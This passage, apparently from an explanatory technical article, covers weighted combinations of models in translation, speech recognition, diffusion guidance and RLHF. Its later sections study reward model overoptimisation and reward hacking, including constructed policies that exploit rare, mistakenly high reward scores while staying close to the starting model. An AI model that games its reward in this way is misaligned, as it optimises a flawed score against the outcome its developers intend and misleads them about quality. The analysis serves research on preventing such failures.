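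This interpretation fails once the channel weight changes from 1. When p(x | y) is raised to a power, it no longer adds up to 1 over all possible recordings, and the total differs between candidates. The result is a log-linear model, which scores each candidate by a weighted sum and can turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. Those shares are sensible estimates of probability if the weights were fitted to make the correct answers probable, but tuning for BLEU or word errors fits only the ranking.

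With exact models and weights of 1, A's lead of 1 would mean that A has a 73% probability of being right, if one of the two must be right. Doubling both weights raises the lead to 2, which the same formula converts to 88%, but it doesn't change the system's output for any input. A captioning service that sends doubtful transcripts to a human should therefore not use the raw score to select them, at least until it has checked how often transcripts with each score are wrong.

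The weights still determine how much a gain under one model can offset a loss under the other. With a language model weight of 0.5, the system will accept a sentence that is 7.4 times less probable under the language model if it is more than 2.7 times as probable under the channel model.

### Better search can give worse translations

No system can score every possible sentence, so most use beam search. At each step, it extends every partial candidate with each possible next token and keeps only the highest-scoring few. The number it keeps is the beam width. A width of 1 is called greedy search, and a wider beam means more optimisation pressure.

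In older statistical translation systems, widening the beam usually improved both the score and the translation, with diminishing returns. But Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that quality almost always peaked and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations.

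Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the highest-scoring translation of every sentence in a test set of 2,169. Each new token can only lower a translation's log probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete one found so far. This avoided searching every possible translation, which would be infeasible.

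| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model scored an empty translation highest for more than half of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search worked because it failed to find these empty translations. A larger and better model still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

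This drift occurred under extreme optimisation pressure with a single direct model. Adding other models doesn't necessarily remove it, because a language model's log probability also falls with each extra token.

An empty translation can be more probable than a correct one. If a model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.6, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be more probable than that sentence.

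Stahlberg and Byrne treat this as a model error, and it may well be one, but a perfectly accurate model could produce the same result. Suppose the translation is missing from one training pair in 10,000. An accurate model would give the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000 and spread the rest over many good wordings, each of which could be less probable than that. The error would then come from choosing the single most probable output, so improving the model's probabilities would not fix it.

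Faulty training data does have this effect in at least one case, where some training pairs contain a copy of the source instead of a translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that an English–French system produced such copies for 2.6% of sentences with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam width of 20. The first copied word is improbable, so a narrow beam tends to discard it. Each later word is easy to predict, so if a wide beam keeps the first word, the copy can end up with a very high score.

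Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with the length fixed, on the 48.3% of sentences for which it finished in time. With the length set to that of the beam-search output, exact search matched beam search at 37.0 BLEU. With the length of the human reference, it reached 37.9. For these sentences, exact search had hurt quality almost entirely by producing translations of the wrong length.

### Repairs for length

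Ruling out empty output does not remove a general preference for short output, which needs a correction at every length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source's length, many outputs clustered not far above that minimum.

A length bonus adds a fixed amount to a candidate's score for each token. Speech engineers call this term a word insertion penalty and usually give it the opposite sign, to stop a recogniser from transcribing noise as extra short words. Length normalisation divides the log probability by the number of tokens, so candidates are ranked by their average per token. The comparison below applies both methods to a truncated translation, a full one, and the full one with the fifty repetitions from the earlier example, at −0.1 each.

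| Candidate | Tokens | Log probability | With a bonus of 0.5 per token | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 4 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Full | 8 | −5.6 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Full with repetition | 58 | −10.6 | 18.4 | −0.18 |

Both repairs correctly score the full translation above the truncated one, but they score the repetition even higher. They work only if the search never reaches the output in the third row.

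*LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a speech recogniser built around a large language model. With length normalisation and a beam width of 32, the recogniser sometimes added more than 500 words to a single utterance. Without normalisation, it left words out when the beam was wider.

In translation the results are milder. Koehn and Knowles found that normalisation improved the best quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell with wider beams. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, exact search with normalisation produced translations of about the right length and scored 36.4, compared with 27.2 without it. Ordinary beam search without normalisation scored 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne object that length corrections have no justification in probability theory and often work only for the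 beam width that engineers tuned them for.

Bhosale and colleagues divide only the direct model's score by the output length. They divide the channel and language model scores by the source length, which only makes the weights of those two models depend on that length. This second division doesn't favor longer output, because every candidate has the same source.

Length corrections also affect when a search should stop. Without them, an unfinished candidate that scores below a finished one can never overtake it. With a length bonus or a score averaged over length, it might, so a system that stops at the first finished candidate may miss a better one. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that a better stopping rule alone added 0.9 BLEU to a system with length normalisation.

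### The penalty hidden in a weak search

Beam search works well for translation even though it misses the best-scoring translation most of the time. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) explain this in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* by showing that beam search is equivalent to an exact search for a different objective with an extra penalty.

The penalty depends on surprisal, the negative log probability of each token given the text before it. For greedy search, the equivalent objective is

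log p(y | x) − λ · Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)².

As λ grows without limit, the best output under this objective is exactly the one that greedy search produces. Meister and colleagues prove a similar result for wider beams, using sets of candidates instead of single tokens.

Suppose that an ordinary translation takes ten steps, each with a surprisal of 1 and each the most probable choice available. Its log probability is −10 and its penalty is zero. An empty translation ends the sentence in one step, with a surprisal of 9. Its log probability is −9, so an exact search without the penalty chooses it. The penalty for that step is (9 − 1)² = 64. With λ = 0.1, the empty translation's score falls to −15.4, below the ordinary translation's −10, so the search chooses the ordinary translation.

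Meister and colleagues then added several such penalties to the objective and searched more thoroughly. On an English–French test, plain beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a beam width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500. With the best explicit penalty, BLEU stayed at about 36 at a width of 500. Exact search with the greedy penalty also came close to the best beam-search results.

They explain this with the hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. The results support the penalty more strongly than this explanation. The penalties that measured evenness most directly did worst, and the ones that did better also penalized high surprisal itself. A simpler explanation is that narrow search avoids very improbable steps, which often led to bad translations in these models.

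The objective engineers write down can differ from the one their system effectively optimises. For example, a team that replaces a narrow beam with a more thorough search also removes a penalty that may not appear in its formula.

### Speech recognition with large language models

Modern speech recognisers already contain internal language models, and many developers now run them without an external one. Zeineldeen and colleagues found that an external model still helps. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, it reduced the word error rate from 5.00% to 3.88%. The reduction was much larger, from 40.83% to 18.05%, when the recogniser had access to only 0.3 seconds of audio at a time.

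A small language model trained on text from the same domain reduced errors more than an unmodified general-purpose one. Unmodified versions of Qwen2, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced errors from 5.02% to between 4.29% and 4.42%, while the domain-trained model, with about 0.4 billion parameters, reached 3.75%. The larger Qwen2 did better, at 3.65%, only after Zeineldeen and colleagues trained it further on the same text and gave it the recogniser's vocabulary.

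The main alternative to adding scores is to feed the sound into the language model and train everything as one system. Schmitt and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same language models and speech data. On recordings like those in training, adding the scores of separate models gave a word error rate of 5.73%, against 5.89% for the best integrated version with a 7-billion-parameter model. On a public leaderboard with more varied speech, a smaller integrated system did better, with 10.29% against 11.06%. Its advantage came from unfamiliar material such as meetings and earnings calls.

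Schmitt and colleagues say that the reason for the reversal needs more analysis. One possibility, which their experiments don't test, is that a weight tuned on familiar speech works poorly on unfamiliar speech. The acoustic score is less reliable when a recording is noisy, and a fixed weight can't adjust for that.

The table provides some evidence on the most probable outputs of large language models. It gives word error rates on the main test set, using Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and no length normalisation.

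| Beam width | Integrated model alone | Separate recogniser and language model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.34% | 5.91% |
| 16 | 6.42% | 5.84% |
| 32 | 6.51% | 5.83% |

Wider beams made the integrated model slightly worse and the combination slightly better. Adding a CTC score to the integrated model also stopped wider beams from harming it. Bhosale and colleagues had similarly found in translation that wider beams helped the noisy-channel combination but not direct models alone. This may be because the second score has to account for the whole input. A transcript that leaves out half of the words or repeats a phrase fifty times matches the recording badly, even if it is probable as text.

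Larger models may need this protection less. With Qwen2's own vocabulary, adding the CTC score reduced the integrated model's error rate from 6.88% to 6.14% at 0.5 billion parameters, but only from 6.13% to 6.05% at 7 billion. The translation results also fit this pattern, since Stahlberg and Byrne's larger model gave empty output the highest score half as often as their smaller one. However, Schmitt and colleagues tried beam widths only up to 32, and in 2019 a width of 100 still missed the top-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. A speech model that works well at a width of 32 could still give its highest score to an empty transcript.

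## Guiding an image generator with a second model

An image generator builds a picture in many small steps, so engineers usually let a second model influence every step. A speech recogniser can instead use a second model to compare whole sentences.

Most work on guiding an image generator with a second model concerns diffusion models. During training, engineers add random noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Reversing the sign of the prediction and rescaling it gives an estimate of the gradient of log p(xₜ), where xₜ is the noisy image. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the image's probability at that noise level. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so engineers can try to sample from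 the product of two models' distributions by adding their gradients.

### Guidance with and without a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, separately trained a classifier to recognise the contents of noisy images. At each denoising step, the sampler works out how to change the pixels so that the classifier becomes surer of the requested class c. It multiplies this direction by a scale s and follows

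∇ log p(xₜ) + s · ∇ log p(c | xₜ).

Under Bayes' rule, the scale s should be 1. At that scale, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they visibly didn't match it. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100%, and at a scale of 10, a request for corgis produced much more convincing corgis.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They objected that it has to learn from noisy images, which rules out ready-made classifiers. They also pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, so the images might do well on classifier-based quality measures without being better. Their method uses one network and hides the label from it in a random 10% or 20% of training examples, so that it learns to estimate the gradient both with and without a label.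 By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient of log p(c | xₜ), and the sampler follows

∇ log p(xₜ) + γ · [∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)].

The guidance scale γ plays the same role as s. When γ is 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary conditional model, and when γ is above 1, it exaggerates the effect of the label. The method needs two passes through the network at each step. The two components are no longer separately trained, although Ho and Salimans note that they could be.

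According to *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024), almost all text-to-image diffusion models used this method by 2024, with the prompt as c. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that it gives better images than guiding with a classifier does because a classifier can predict the label while ignoring most of the image, but p(xₜ | c) has to account for the whole image.

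### The nominal target

Both formulas are meant to sample images from

p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, rescaled to sum to 1.

As in text decoding, multiplying a log probability by γ raises the probability to the power γ. With γ = 2, an image that is 90% likely to be a corgi gets a weight nine times as large as one that is 30% likely, compared with three times as large when γ = 1. The same formula describes the ideal policy under a KL penalty if an exponentiated reward replaces the class probability.

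The sampler draws from this target only if γ is 1. Diffusion sampling is correct only if the gradient at each noise level is that of the target with noise added. Guidance adds noise to each part and then multiplies the noised parts together, which gives a different distribution.

Bradley and Nakkiran show this with an example simple enough to solve exactly, in which each "image" is a single number. All images together follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, images in the requested class have a variance of 1, and γ is 3. By Bayes' rule, the nominal target is proportional to p(x | c)³ · p(x)⁻². A normal density with variance v is proportional to exp(−x²/2v), so multiplying densities adds their values of 1/v, and raising a density to a power multiplies its 1/v by that power. The target therefore has

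1/v = 3 · (1/1) − 2 · (1/2) = 2,

which is a variance of 0.5.

Now add noise with variance t. The target's variance becomes 0.5 + t, but multiplying the noised parts gives

1/v = 3/(1 + t) − 2/(2 + t).

At t = 1 the first method gives a variance of 1.5 and the second gives 1.2.

The deterministic sampler starts at a very large noise level T, with samples of variance T, and lowers t to zero by following dx/dt = −½ · (gradient). For a normal distribution the gradient is −x/v, so dx/dt = x/(2v). Every sample shrinks by the same factor, and the variance V of the samples obeys dV/dt = V/v. Inserting the guided value of 1/v and integrating gives

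V = K · (1 + t)³ / (2 + t)².

K is 1, because V starts at T and the fraction is close to t when t is large. At t = 0, V is therefore 1/4, half the variance of the nominal target. The product of the parts is narrower than the noised target at every noise level above zero, so each step pulls the samples slightly too far towards the centre. With the correct value, v = 0.5 + t, the same equation gives V = 1/2 at t = 0.

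Another common sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Bradley and Nakkiran solve that case too, and their formulas give these variances.

| Guidance scale γ | Nominal target | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

This error occurs even with exact models, so better training would not remove it. At a scale of 3, the deterministic sampler's output is as narrow as the nominal target would be at a scale of 7. The size of the error may differ for real images, though. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice, and leave the reason open.

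### Where strong guidance sends samples

Guidance can also move samples to the wrong place. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) considers two classes that don't overlap. The class probability of a clean image is then always 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the nominal target is the same at every guidance scale above zero. Guided samples nevertheless concentrate near the edge of their class farthest from the other class. Noise makes the classes overlap, so a noisy image is more likely to belong to its class the farther it lies from the other one, and guidance strengthens the push in that direction. Chidambaram and colleagues prove the effect in one dimension and link it to the tendency of strongly guided images to resemble archetypes of their class.

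*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) also finds that a classifier pushes samples away from its decision boundary, and that a larger guidance scale strengthens this push. Two classifiers can send samples along entirely different paths.

Strong guidance can also make samples overshoot the edge of their class before returning as the noise falls. During the overshoot, they pass through regions where the network had little training data and its gradients may be wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which, at a large guidance scale, even a tiny average error in the gradients leaves most samples outside the range of the data. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

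Chidambaram and colleagues suggest raising the scale only until such signs appear. On handwritten digits, the images looked best at γ = 4, the largest scale they tried that didn't make samples overshoot and return. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they saw no such return even at 25, but pixel values began to leave the valid range above 5. Images at 5 looked best. The rule takes almost no work to apply, but the evidence for it is thin because they judged quality by eye on small sets of images.

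### Image quality against diversity

Dhariwal and Nichol measured precision, recall and FID as they raised the guidance scale, using ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. FID measures the distance between the two collections, so it reflects both quality and diversity, and lower is better.

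| Generator | Classifier scale | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | None | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.2 |
| Without labels | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.0 |
| Without labels | 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.0 |
| With labels | None | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| With labels | 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| With labels | 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.1 |

The best result comes from adding a classifier to a generator that already uses the label, which counts the label twice. With that generator, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 increased precision by 0.06 and reduced recall by 0.20.

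Classifier-free guidance has the same trade-off. In Ho and Salimans's tests on smaller ImageNet images, FID improved from 7.3 to 2.4 as γ rose from 1 to 1.3, then worsened to 21.5 at γ = 5. The Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can label confidently, rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Tuning γ for the Inception score would therefore lead to the strongest guidance, while tuning it for FID would lead to almost the weakest.

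### Correcting the sampler

One repair is to pause at each noise level and let the sample settle. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that make repeated random moves until the samples follow a chosen distribution. The simplest version takes a small step along the combined gradient, adds a little noise, and repeats. At each level the samples then approach the product of the noised parts. This product still differs from the noised target, but the difference no longer matters because the two are identical once the noise reaches zero.

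Du and colleagues tested this on a product of two simple two-dimensional distributions. The average log probability of the samples under the true product was −6.5 with ordinary sampling and 2.4 with MCMC. Ordinary sampling with enough extra steps to use as much computation as MCMC reached only −2.9, so the gain didn't come from added computation alone.

Their improvements on images are larger but harder to interpret. When a classifier guided an ImageNet generator, MCMC raised the share of images that a classifier recognised as the requested class from 18.6% to 89.9%. However, their formula for this experiment has a scale of 1, at which ordinary sampling would be correct if the models were exact. The improvement therefore probably came from reducing the effects of model errors and of a limited number of steps. An experiment on generating shapes at given positions also suggests this. MCMC raised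 accuracy from 57.4% to 62.3% with five positions combined, but from 70.8% to 79.1% with a single position, where there was no product to correct.

MCMC sampling can take five times as long. It can be more accurate if the network also outputs a probability, up to a constant, because the sampler can then check moves and reject bad ones. This raised the ImageNet figure to 94.6%, but it doubles the memory and computation needed.

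Bradley and Nakkiran prove that ordinary guidance already contains a weak form of this correction. With very small steps, the sampler that adds fresh noise is equivalent to alternating between a denoising step with the plain conditional model and one MCMC step aimed at a guidance scale of 2γ − 1. The correction is weak because one MCMC step is too few for the samples to settle.

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the usual steps and correct the result by weighting the samples. The system generates images in a batch, periodically copying heavily weighted images and dropping lightly weighted ones. Each image gains weight in proportion to the squared difference between its conditional and unconditional gradients. In the Gaussian example, the two gradients differ by x/((1 + t)(2 + t)), so samples far from the centre gain the most weight,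 which restores the missing spread.

The weights use gradients that the sampler has already computed, so they need no extra computation per image. But someone who wants one picture has to generate a batch, and the method is exact only with exact gradients and an unlimited number of samples. Skreta and colleagues report that it improves text-to-image guidance and the design of molecules with several required properties.

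None of these samplers can make a poor classifier reliable. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) instead trains the classifier to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary classifier guidance.

### Whether missing the nominal target matters

The nominal target was not chosen at users' request. Bradley and Nakkiran argue that how good an image looks doesn't measure how closely it follows the training data, since generated images can look better than real ones. A model trained on cluttered pictures from the web may serve its users better if guidance favors images with a single clear subject. Guidance may also help by keeping samples in regions where the network's gradients are accurate, as it did in a small experiment they ran. On this view, the formula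 is only a way to get sharper images, and engineers can set the scale by looking at the resulting images.

This reply seems right for a person who wants one good picture, though Bradley and Nakkiran support it with argument rather than data on what viewers prefer. But it means the scale has no fixed meaning. In the Gaussian example, a team that liked the results at a scale of 3 and then switched to an exact sampler would have to raise the scale to 7 to get the same results.

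The reply is weaker when variety matters. A drop in recall from 0.63 to 0.32 can't be seen in any single image, and Ho and Salimans warn that losing diversity may do harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented. The reply fails when the formula defines what the user needs. For example, Skreta and colleagues also use their method to sample from a specified probability distribution at different temperatures, where samples that cover too narrow a range are wrong.

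## A learned reward with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Chatbot developers also combine a generator with a separately trained scoring model, but they usually retrain the generator instead of steering it while it runs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring model is a reward model, or a sum of several. The generator is a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. The standard objective for a new policy π, given the starting model π₀, is

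average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The weight β sets how much extra reward justifies a given distance from the starting model.

### The ideal policy is a product

For a single prompt, write r(y) for the reward of a response y. The objective is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Now define another distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

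where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), π₀ cancels and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

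It is a product of two separately trained models, like the translation and image systems. In log space, the starting model has weight 1 and the reward has weight 1/β, so lowering β has the same effect as raising a guidance scale.

If the reward model's probabilities are accurate, people prefer a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's by odds of about 2.7 to 1. When β is 1, π* multiplies the starting model's odds of giving that response rather than the other by the same factor. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 7.4, the square of that factor. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that works with one reward model may be much too low for another.

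OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), use an objective with a third term:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · average of log π(x) over pretraining text x.

The last term favors policies that still predict general text well. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had worsened the models' results on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty gives limited protection against this, since it is computed only on responses to the training prompts. Setting γ to zero recovers the standard objective. A larger γ probably limits how far training can raise the reward, because the same parameters handle both general text and responses to prompts.

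### A rare response with a mistaken score

Suppose the starting model gives three responses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The first two scores are correct, but the third response should score 0. The formula for π* gives these results.

| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
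| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 86.4% | 13.4% | 0.3% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 76.7% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 6.6 | 0.08 |

Lowering β raises the target at first, because it moves probability from the first response to the second. Between β = 1.5 and β = 1, the third, mistaken response takes over, and the target falls below its starting value while the average reward rises eightfold. The third response overtakes the first when exp(10/β) exceeds 9,000, at a β of about 1.1. A developer who tested only values of 1.5 and above would have seen the target improve and missed the later decline.

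Actual training may never reach this policy. Reinforcement learning has to sample the third response before it can reinforce it, and at first that happens about once in 10,000 attempts. But a language model can produce a vast number of rare responses, and the reward model may overrate many of them.

### Best-of-n sampling

Sampling from π* exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning approximates π* by changing the model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no β, and the optimisation pressure depends on n.

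We can still calculate its distance from the starting model. Describe each response by the share u of the starting model's responses that it outscores. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n · u^(n−1), assuming no ties. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which works out as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

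### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, is the founding study measuring drift under a learned reward. Measuring the target throughout many training runs would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each one and used the gold score as the target.

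With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero gain at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

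Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. No simple formula fitted the small models' own scores well.

Larger reward models did better. As their size grew, b fell smoothly, while a hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit came from a later and gentler decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which training produces responses unlike any the reward model learned from. They attribute part of the shortfall before the peak to ordinary noise.

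More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data brought no gain, but one pass over four times as much data gave substantially better results. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

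KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and for the same drift from the target. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. A limit on KL divergence that suits best-of-n could therefore stop reinforcement learning long before its peak.

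Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate how much it would help to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the gold score rises by b · d · log k. They calculated this result rather than measuring it in an experiment, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

The gold model makes all these measurements practical, but it leaves out the error that arises when people prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. A policy that exploits this error would do well on human labels and still miss the target.

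### The penalty worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in almost all of these runs. When they added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher score from the small reward model at any given distance from the starting model, as the theory predicts, but the gold score at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, and a developer could get the same effect by ending training sooner.

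This result weakens the case for using β to get a better policy, but it comes from one setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to other training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This also slows the policy's movement away from the starting model, so even the runs with a β of zero were somewhat restrained.

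### Later tests of the curves

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines training a policy directly on human comparisons. Its target is the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written answer, which the formula predicted with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

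Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the target values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt.

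Best-of-n sampling gives an intuition for both limits. The best of n normal draws averages about σ · √(2 · log n), and choosing it produces a KL divergence K of about log n, so the limit is σ · √(2K). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which only a share p are relevant. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than the best of these 2pM responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about log(2pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3.

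Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. For the two larger models with error-free labels, the square root of log M fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse in every case, which is probably the more useful result for someone deciding how much data to buy.

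These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they don't confirm the rule for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The bound also gives only the most that a policy can gain, not how quickly the target falls after the peak. Gao's curves remain the main evidence for that rate.

### Why a KL penalty fails with heavy tails

In the three-response example, raising β from 1 to 2 almost eliminated the mistaken response. But if errors have heavy tails, no value of β is high enough to prevent such mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very rarely gives a response with an enormous score.

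In the power law from earlier, the share of responses scoring above t is 1/t³, so doubling t makes such responses eight times rarer. We can construct a new model by raising the total probability of these responses to 1/t and slightly reducing the probability of all the others.

| Threshold t | Share above t at the start | New share | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
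| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |

The gain stays the same while the distance from the starting model shrinks towards zero. Multiplying the new share by a constant multiplies the gain by the same constant, so a policy can reach any average reward while barely moving from the starting model. If the huge scores are errors, the target hardly changes. The sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite for every β. With an exponential tail, which counts as light, the same construction gains about 1, but the distance approaches 1 instead of zero.

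The earlier result for independent, light-tailed errors also holds with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the target is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the target's value without limit.

Their tests suggest that current reward models are closer to this second case. They used two open models to score 30,000 random token sequences each, and used one of the two to score another 16,000 sequences from a chatbot. Most results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring inputs. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the scores are only indirect evidence about errors.

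If tails are light, the fall in the target that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think errors depend on the target, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses contain errors. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large errors, even though the tails are light.

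It is unclear whether training would find the policies in the table, because many other policies also score highly. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the policies in the table, but it can distort a target that itself has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

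### Changing what the penalty measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of a penalty but replace KL divergence. They assume only that reward and target have a positive correlation ρ on the starting policy's behavior, and they count a policy as reward hacking if training on the reward makes it worse than the starting policy. In place of KL divergence they use the chi-squared divergence,

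χ² = average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π, minus 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so making a response 6,500 times as probable adds far less to it than to χ². In that example, the mistaken response became that much more probable at β = 1, where the KL divergence is 5.4 and χ² is about 4,260. At β = 2, the KL divergence is 0.07 and χ² is 1.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

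gain in target ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.95. At β = 2 the formula guarantees that the target rises by at least 0.05, and it does rise by 0.05. At β = 1 the formula guarantees only that the loss is no more than 0.02, which is also what happens.

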